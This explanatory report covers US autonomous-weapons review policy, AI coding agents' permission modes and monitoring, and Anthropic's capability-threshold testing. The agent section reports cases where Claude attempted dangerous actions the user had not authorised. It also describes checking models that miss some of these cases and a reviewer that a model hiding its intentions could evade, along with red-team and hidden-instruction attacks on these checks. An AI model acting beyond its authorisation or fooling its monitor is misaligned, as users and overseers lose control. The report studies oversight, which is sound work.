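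All three officials have to approve a weapon, so any one of them can stop it. If they refuse, the directive's flowchart ends with "Do not develop or field the system." This gives them more power than Arizona had over Uber. But they aren't fully independent. The under secretaries for research and acquisition are also responsible for getting new weapons to the troops, and all three officials answer to a Secretary of Defense who may want the weapon soon.

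The directive sets no pass mark. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It says this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would have that. This is reasonable, but it leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

### Weapons that don't need the review

Four categories are exempt from the senior review, though not from ordinary testing and legal review:

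- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles during operations
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which might include a device that jams a drone's radio

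The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the targets are equipment rather than people.

The 2023 edition widened these exemptions, which now also cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the news site Breaking Defense that "defending" could be interpreted broadly. In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies in enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval. If the robot then wandered near a tank formation, it could fight the tanks, which usually have people inside.

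The update also let a supervised weapon qualify even if it is away from the base it defends. Its supervisor can then be far away, and Breaking Defense points out that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody can see what it is doing. Firing unsupervised could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but a mistake by the weapon could kill people.

In 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's senior review did not exist then, but it would not have applied anyway because the Patriot's automatic mode is exempt.

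### Taking one drone through the flowchart

Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies into an area where the enemy is jamming radio signals, searches a fixed zone for mobile missile launchers, and dives into any launcher it recognises. The first step in the flowchart is to check whether the drone falls under an earlier approval or is intended only for semi-autonomous use. This drone is new, so no earlier approval covers it. It also counts as autonomous, because its operator would choose a type of vehicle rather than particular launchers.

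The drone does not qualify for an exemption from the senior review because it attacks rather than defends, it carries explosives, and nobody can supervise it once the jamming cuts its radio link. The Army therefore sends its request to the Pentagon's policy office.

At the first review, the Army would have to show that the drone is designed to stay in its zone and give up after a set time. It would also have to explain how the drone distinguishes a launcher from a fuel tanker, and present a plan for testing it against decoys. After building the drone, the Army would return with the test results.

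The calculation for driverless miles also applies to these tests. To be 95 percent confident that the drone picks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 100 attacks, the Army would need about 300 test attacks in a row without an error. It could simulate some of them, but the results would hold only for the decoys and terrain that the testers had thought of. Under the directive, officials decide whether an error rate of 1 in 100 is low enough or 300 tests are too many.

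If the Army later retrained the drone to hunt command vehicles, it would need both approvals again only if the new version "substantially" differed from the old one. The Army would be the first to judge whether the difference was substantial.

The Army could also avoid the review. If an operator picks out each launcher on a screen before the link drops, the drone counts as semi-autonomous. This could make it safer, because a person has looked at each target, but the launcher may have moved by the time the drone arrives. The Army could also keep using the drone only in exercises and call it an experiment for years, or it could ask for a waiver.

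### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-highest official, can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the need has passed.

The waiver removes only the senior review, in which three senior officials must agree before a weapon goes ahead. A weapon that receives a waiver must still go through realistic testing and a legal review, and allow appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon's independent testing office would still evaluate the tests of any weapon it oversees, but the directive doesn't give that office a veto over fielding.

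An emergency route makes sense, since troops under attack by a new kind of drone can't wait for two rounds of approval. But the White House's June 2026 memorandum on military AI sets tighter limits on a different kind of waiver. An agency that would otherwise have to end its contract with an AI company can get an exception for at most a year, and must report it in writing within 30 days. The 2023 directive has no such limits on waivers for autonomous weapons, although Congress has since added a duty to report.

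### What is known about its use

In March 2019, when the rule was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

After the 2023 update, the Pentagon stopped saying whether it had reviewed any autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, a spokesperson said in September 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Asked again whether any weapon had been assessed at all, the spokesperson had nothing to add. The closest the department came to a disclosure was at a conference that August, when a senior defence official said, "We have started that process", and suggested that the details were classified. The official may have meant that a weapon was under review or only that the new procedure was in use.

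As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The number of reviews, refusals and waivers appears to be unknown outside the government.

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep quiet about particular weapons, because an enemy who knows that a drone chooses its own targets can prepare decoys. The reason for keeping the total number of reviews secret is less clear, since the Pentagon said in 2019 that there had been none. Perhaps a count of one or two would reveal a secret programme.

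### Why no weapon needed the review by 2019

The 2019 statement has several possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon qualified, because the most autonomous ones were still experiments | Reviews begin when those programmes reach formal development | Advanced programmes such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship were still experimental in early 2023, and an official said later that year that the process had started |
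| The exemptions cover most autonomous weapons | Reviews stay rare as autonomy spreads, and the services hold many records of exemptions | Older systems such as Phalanx fit the exemptions, but the Pentagon hasn't published its records |
| Programmes steered clear of the review | Services keep approval steps that the software doesn't need, and requests rise once the procedure is clearer | Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says the 2012 text didn't explain how to start a review |
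| The Deputy Secretary waived it | Waiver documents exist | None is public |

The last explanation is possible because a weapon with a waiver would not have been "required" to undergo the review. Breaking Defense also noticed this ambiguity. But nothing else suggests that the Pentagon granted waivers in those years, when the United States was less worried about falling behind in drones.

The first two explanations together seem enough to explain the count of zero in 2019. The autonomous weapons the United States was known to have in service were mostly defensive, and the newer ones were still in the laboratory or on test ranges. These explanations are less convincing now that the military wants to buy autonomous drones in large numbers. If the count is still zero, the exemptions or avoidance would have to explain more of it.

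Avoidance of the review would be hard to detect from outside, and it wouldn't always be bad. If a service keeps an operator in charge of each strike to avoid the paperwork, the review requirement has preserved human supervision even though no review took place. But the requirement might also discourage a service from developing an autonomous weapon that would hit fewer bystanders than the missile it replaced.

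Some experts expected the 2023 revision to reduce avoidance. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, thought it was meant as a "green light" because managers would know what they had to do. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was more critical, saying the revision was "not a policy of self-restraint".

### Replicator and the money behind speed

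The Pentagon has set several deadlines for fielding drones. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to counter China's larger forces. At the deadline, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds.

Seven months before announcing Replicator, Hicks had approved the new edition of the directive. As Deputy Secretary she could also waive the review, so she was responsible for both the deadline and exceptions to the safety check. The Columbia investigators had criticised NASA for a similar arrangement. There is no evidence that she waived any reviews. She said that Replicator's drones were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and many of them may never have needed the review.

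Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The budget request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much, according to CSIS. A programme that large needs weapons to buy, and its managers will want them approved quickly.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also tried to shorten other approvals. A memo that autumn aimed to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many such weapons are defensive and would probably be exempt from senior review anyway.

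### The rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered

Under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed in June 2026, the Pentagon had until September 3 to update the directive. By early December, the Pentagon had not published an update, and it is unclear whether it is late or has issued one without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so some members may know more than the public.

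Outsiders therefore can't tell what the rewrite changes or whether it keeps the senior review. In the memorandum, the White House tells agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't say whether it considers the senior review an unnecessary barrier.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as shifting priority from governance to speed. Two former officials find more balance in the text in their joint article, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 edition, sees more continuity than change and says the update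 was already expected. He is unsure whether this White House will carry out the parts about accountability.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has written to Hegseth asking what the Pentagon is considering. He told NOTUS in June that he had not received a reply and that he feared the department would move too fast.

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, so the yearly reviews that NSPM-11 requires would help keep it current. But each revision could also give the Pentagon a chance to loosen a condition just before a particular weapon would have to meet it. Because the reviews are secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a change fixed a problem with the policy or relaxed it to accommodate a weapon.

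### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. The team setting it up aims to have an initial version working by October 1, 2027. A November 30 memo set earlier targets, including a nominee for commander by January 7 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

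None of the milestones in Vincent's account concerns testing or the senior review. That is weak evidence of neglect, since the memo is one page long and deals with setting up an organisation. A line about Congress, which has to authorise a new command of this kind, is more telling. According to the memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't come, so the organisers are at least planning to keep to their date without it.

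The command would have powers similar to those of a military service. The 2023 directive requires the services, the defence agencies and US Special Operations Command, which already has some of these powers, to submit weapons for review. It doesn't name Autonomous Warfare Command, which didn't exist then. Unless the rewrite adds it, the new command and the service that supplies its drones could each leave the submission to the other. If it is added, one organisation with a mission to field autonomous systems quickly would classify, test and then use them.

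### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a different kind of limit. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and gave the company an ultimatum in late February (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press).

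Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers it considers a danger to military systems, and turned to other vendors. The dispute went to court.

The Pentagon already had a review for autonomous weapons when it fought with Anthropic over the company's restriction, but the restriction would have added a gate that the company controlled. The review is only department policy, so the Deputy Secretary can waive it and the department can rewrite it, while a limit in a contract stays in force until the company agrees to change it. A use can also be lawful without having passed the review.

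The Pentagon had a serious objection to this, which was that an unelected private company would decide what the military could do, and commanders might find in the middle of a war that a supplier had forbidden something they needed. Anthropic could answer that it knows its models' weaknesses better than any customer does, and that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that this left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limit.

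NSPM-11 settled part of this question in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Other suppliers now know they could lose their government business if they insist on a limit like Anthropic's.

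Most military uses of a model like Claude would not need the senior review. According to NOTUS, Claude helped organise about 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but as planning software rather than as part of a weapon. The same article describes the mistaken strike on an Iranian girls' school, which the military's records reportedly still listed as a military facility. The public record doesn't establish what part AI played in that strike. Even a strict review of autonomous drones wouldn't catch an outdated entry in a target database.

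### What Congress can see and what it may change

Congress has mostly asked for information. It requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 added a duty to notify Congress of waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, this duty is now part of the US Code, so it doesn't depend on the Pentagon's own policy.

Having to notify Congress makes it riskier for a Deputy Secretary to use the waiver casually, because members can ask questions or cut a programme's money. But the Deputy Secretary doesn't need anyone's consent. The notice requirement also creates an incentive to use an exemption instead, because exemptions require no notice.

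The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026 in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it in a yearly revision. The military would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. Investigators have no comparable database for autonomous weapons today, at least in public, and near misses are often the earliest evidence that a system is unsafe.

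The draft bans AI and autonomy from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons it requires human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of how the system selected its targets. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, contributed the principle of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

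The Senate text's supervision requirement could be much stricter than the current directive, depending on how lawyers interpret it. The Army's hypothetical drone works beyond radio contact, so no operator could watch it or call it back. The directive allows this if the drone stays within its time and area limits and breaks off when it can't. Under a strict reading of the Senate text, the drone might be illegal. The committee probably didn't intend that, because it also urges the Pentagon in the same draft to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

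The draft bill had support from both parties in committee. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell, 2026) argued that Congress's proposals still left important gaps in protecting civilians. The bill was not yet law in early December.

### Whether speed or testing protects more people

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also harms people. Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and jamming disables them or sends them off course. CSIS reports that a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically requires three to six people, many of them close enough to the front to be targets. A drone that can finish its mission alone lets those people stay further back. CSIS also reports that the US military used 155 aircraft to rescue the two crew members of a jet shot down over Iran in April 2026, a rescue that an uncrewed aircraft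 would not have needed.

Russia improves its V2U drone with each use in Ukraine, and CSIS also warns that the United States can't match this learning by deliberating. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," it writes. CSIS is less consistent about how far ahead Russia is, saying in one place that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

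Even if Russia is ahead, this doesn't show that the senior review is holding the United States back. CSIS blames most of the American delay on fragmented software and top-down planning, and recommends experimenting during training and exercises. The directive already allows experiments without senior approval. Its defensive exemptions and the waiver cover many of the emergencies in which waiting would be most dangerous. Nobody has published how long a review takes, so how much delay it causes is unknown.

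The review fits badly with software that changes every few weeks. If an enemy's new jamming method forces a substantial change to a drone's algorithms, the developers may need six signatures before troops can use the new version. A better rule might let the officials approve a range of updates in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. The directive already comes close to this by letting a new version that isn't substantially different rely on an earlier approval.

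Those who want more testing point to how autonomous weapons fail. A tired soldier might mistake a bus for a troop carrier once, but a flaw in a drone's software is in every copy. An enemy who finds the flaw can exploit it repeatedly, for instance by painting decoys or making American vehicles look like targets. The first victims could be the troops the weapon was meant to protect, as they were with the Patriot. Testing the weapon against people who are trying to fool it is the best way to find such flaws before the enemy does.

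Speed and safety conflict less if the Pentagon can test quickly, which takes ranges, staff and money. NSPM-11 orders plans for an AI test range, and the Senate draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office test whether autonomous weapons work against realistic opponents. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

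## How AI agents come to act with less human approval

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The best-documented agents write software on a programmer's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex originally asked permission for many of their steps, but many users now let them proceed without asking. This gives the agent more autonomy, because it does the same work with less supervision. A programmer can make this change with a keystroke, whereas a robotaxi company in California needs 50,000 test miles and a permit to take a similar step.

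### A ladder based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named for what the user does. They illustrate all five with one request, a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked. It might summarise a page the user has opened.
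- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent divide the work. The agent might read reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's tasks at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for advice, such as which research to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may not be able to take over.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. It chooses a format for the report and asks the user to confirm.
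- **Level 5, observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off, but can't redirect it.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability. The same model could work at any of the five levels, so developers don't have to give a more capable model more freedom.

One proposal is for an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, to issue "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests and could refuse to certify the agent. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's model, tools or working environment changed.

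To measure the level, a tester would first have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached the required score, it would count as level 5. Otherwise the tester would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeded. But this measures how much help an agent needs, which reflects its ability more than its design. A capable agent that normally consults its user might finish the tasks alone, and the test would rate it at level 5.

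Certificates would also be hard to keep current. Claude Code went through roughly a hundred version numbers between July and November 2026, although Feng and colleagues would allow faster renewal for minor updates.

The names of the levels can also confuse people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rival scale on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI advises the person, whereas at Feng's level 3 the person advises the AI. Programmers in a pilot survey found Feng's levels slow and difficult to interpret. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) still uses them to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

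Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy. Feng and colleagues partly agree. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for closed simulations and for tasks so complex that human involvement would make the result worse.

### How the permission settings work

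Users of Claude Code choose among several modes, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes. The main ones are:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking the user | What the user still approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | Reads files, explores and writes a plan | The plan, before the agent edits anything |
| **Manual** | Mostly reads and searches files | Most edits, commands and network access |
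| **Accept edits** | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | Most other commands |
| **Auto** | Most actions, with a second AI model checking the riskier ones | Actions the user has marked as always needing approval |
| **Bypass** | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as some dangerous deletions |

Users can also write rules that always allow or always block particular commands. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these rules, so the model can't run a blocked command by ignoring an instruction.

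According to OpenAI, Codex has two separate controls. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, such as where it can write files and whether it can use the network. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission, for example before it leaves the sandbox.

Claude Code users can change modes in a terminal by pressing Shift+Tab. When the program asks permission to run a command in manual mode, it may also offer the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". The offer therefore comes when users are likely to be most annoyed by permission requests, and they can accept it without showing that the agent has worked well so far.

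In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the checking model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An employer can turn auto mode off for its whole organisation.

Auto mode is hard to place on Feng's ladder because its approvals don't come from the user. Bypass mode is close to level 5, although the user can still interrupt and give new instructions.

### What users do as they gain experience

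Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It analysed millions of interactions, including samples of 500,000 Claude Code sessions and nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude did much of the classifying because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

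The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes over the three months to early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Interrupting is a good way to steer an agent, but a destructive command can finish before anyone reacts.

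The comparison is also an imperfect measure of how individuals change, because people who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen and some may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that Claude Code began in manual mode at the time, so part of the increase could come from people finding the setting they wanted.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how much an agent does between instructions, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about 12. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but 20 percent of those about how to do it.

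By the summer, many users had removed most of the checks. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or turned off approval prompts for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

### The evidence published for each less supervised mode

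Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. It argued that approval prompts had stopped working well, since users accepted 93 percent of them, and that people tired of clicking were switching to bypass mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, the checking model blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

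Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement on bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for people who reviewed every action carefully. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using the mode in isolated environments.

OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode than in manual mode. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and a second agent reviews the other 720. It approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asks the user about the remaining three.

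The reviewing agent caught 90 percent of artificial test cases in which Codex overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer, and that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users had chosen another mode. By late November it was the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except for organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

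The main evidence for the change was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so real users might be more alert, but they would have to refuse such commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

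A second comparison provides weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged, so they don't show which mode causes more harm overall.

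Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the checking model. Anthropic strengthened the model in response, which cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 percent. In another company's test, all 720 attempts to hijack Claude in auto mode with hidden instructions failed.

This promotion had more evidence behind it than most promotions for cars. The evidence came before the decision, and Anthropic compared auto mode with a stated standard, the average user clicking through prompts. But Anthropic chose that standard, ran or commissioned the tests and made the decision, so nobody without a stake in the product could block the promotion. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to go ahead, since it reports that business customers using auto mode propose about 25 percent more code changes.

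The average user is a low standard for people who review carefully. After August, a careful reviewer who had never changed the settings would have started new sessions in auto mode, with a notice on the screen. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reliability, habit or convenience

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines every request it receives and still approves about 99 percent.

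Some growth in trust seems to follow good results. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those asked said they supervised an agent less after it had performed reliably several times.

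A similar share said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee described getting used to similar requests and said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, said he wouldn't read anything. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns from past approvals, because those approvals could reflect fatigue rather than preference.

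Reliability alone makes it hard to explain how much autonomy developers give agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that differences between developers explained 28 percent of the variation in autonomy, while the kind of work explained only 2 percent. If developers were responding to an agent's performance, the kind of work should matter more, because agents are presumably better at some kinds than others. Much of the remaining variation could still come from individual developers adjusting to what works for them.

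Knowing of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of one, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review.

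Some problems with agents occur after users turn on automatic approval for convenience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do, so even a careful user might have approved it.

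In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although someone who has just seen 50 harmless requests also has some reason to expect another.

If agents asked for approval less often and people then examined the requests closely, that would suggest the number of requests had been the problem. There is already some sign of this, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of individual requests, although plans also give people more to disagree with. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible. If Claude Code were similar, asking only about irreversible actions would mean roughly one request for every dozen instructions.

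Records of what users do after a mistake would be even more useful. If trust depends on reliability, people should tighten the settings after an agent deletes the wrong file, and loosen them mainly for work it does well. If trust comes from habit, people should approve actions faster with repetition, however well the agent performs. Outside researchers could get some of this evidence from the 20,574 real sessions that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) assembled from public sources. The sessions include users' instructions and agents' actions, but researchers would also need to know which permission mode was on.

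The best evidence on the role of convenience may come from Anthropic's change of default, which reached individual and team plans weeks before business customers. If use of auto mode jumped on each group's date, while the agent was no more reliable than the day before, then people changed their behaviour because of the default rather than their experience with the agent. Anthropic has the data to check this, and to see how many of the new auto-mode users had previously approved actions by hand and how many had used bypass mode.

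## Testing whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

Before users can choose how closely to supervise an agent, the company that built the model has to decide which safeguards the model needs. Under a safety framework, that decision depends on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Nobody can safely test directly whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, so companies rely on substitutes such as exam questions and experiments with volunteers.

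Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a biology trial with human participants for Anthropic but none for the other six, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic describes its tests in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed roughly the same steps in biology and in automated AI research:

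| Step | Biology | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose a threat** | The model helps people make and use a biological weapon | The model speeds up AI development until safety methods can't keep up |
| **Build tests** | Virology questions, multi-step planning tasks, trials with people | Tasks such as making code run faster or training a small model |
| **Draw out the model's best performance** | Use a version without safety training, and give it search and biology tools | Improve the prompts and tools, and usually count the best of 30 attempts |
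| **Compare with a cut-off** | For example, the average score of human virologists | For example, a result that would take an expert eight hours |
| **Seek expert judgement** | Biosecurity specialists question the model | Anthropic's own technical staff say whether it could replace a junior colleague |
| **Decide** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |

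The third step, called elicitation, can greatly change the result. In one test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. The same model therefore appeared capable of either about a day of expert work or more than a working week, depending on the scaffold.

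Before the final decision, Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team critiques the findings, and the company consults outside experts. But one of the two people who decide is the chief executive, who has an interest in releasing the model, so nobody without a stake in the schedule can block the release.

### Ruling out a danger and showing that it exists

Most of Anthropic's tests are designed to rule out a danger by checking for a skill that a dangerous model would need. A model that lacks the skill must be below the threshold. For instance, a model that can't answer questions about handling viruses is unlikely to guide a beginner through making one.

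Answering every question correctly doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it might still fail to help a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying. Showing that the danger is real requires harder tests, often with human participants. Even then, Anthropic's leaders weigh all the evidence rather than treating one result as decisive.

On one set of virology tasks, a score below 50 percent counts towards ruling out that a model has reached the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, and a score above 80 percent counts towards showing that it has. Scores in between call for more testing.

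A test meant to rule out a danger stops being useful once models pass it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, human experts averaged 22.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten that score by early 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 48.3 percent. Anthropic could no longer use the test to argue that its models were safe, but the scores didn't prove they were dangerous.

A framework needs a rule for cases where testing doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that, under the company's policy at the time, a model needed the stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not determined that it was sufficiently far below. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, as California's permits put it on a robotaxi company.

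### The ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous biology answers, and stronger protection against theft. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

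Anthropic had mostly decided to use AI Safety Level 3 protections before it had the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established a need, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were necessary and to start finding their faults.

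The most informative test was a planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 reported average scores of 25 percent for people with only the internet and 63 percent for people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, an improvement, or "uplift", of 2.53 times. Every participant still made errors serious enough to make the plan fail.

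Anthropic had set a limit of 2.8 times for acceptable risk, so Opus 4 was below it. The company decided that the result was too close to rule out the danger. This was reasonable, because with such small groups the true figure could easily have been above 2.8. The trial was also badly suited to measuring high risk. Anthropic had said that an uplift of five times would create significant additional risk, but when the control group scores 25 percent, even a perfect plan is only four times better. (It also had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

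Other evidence pointed the same way. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

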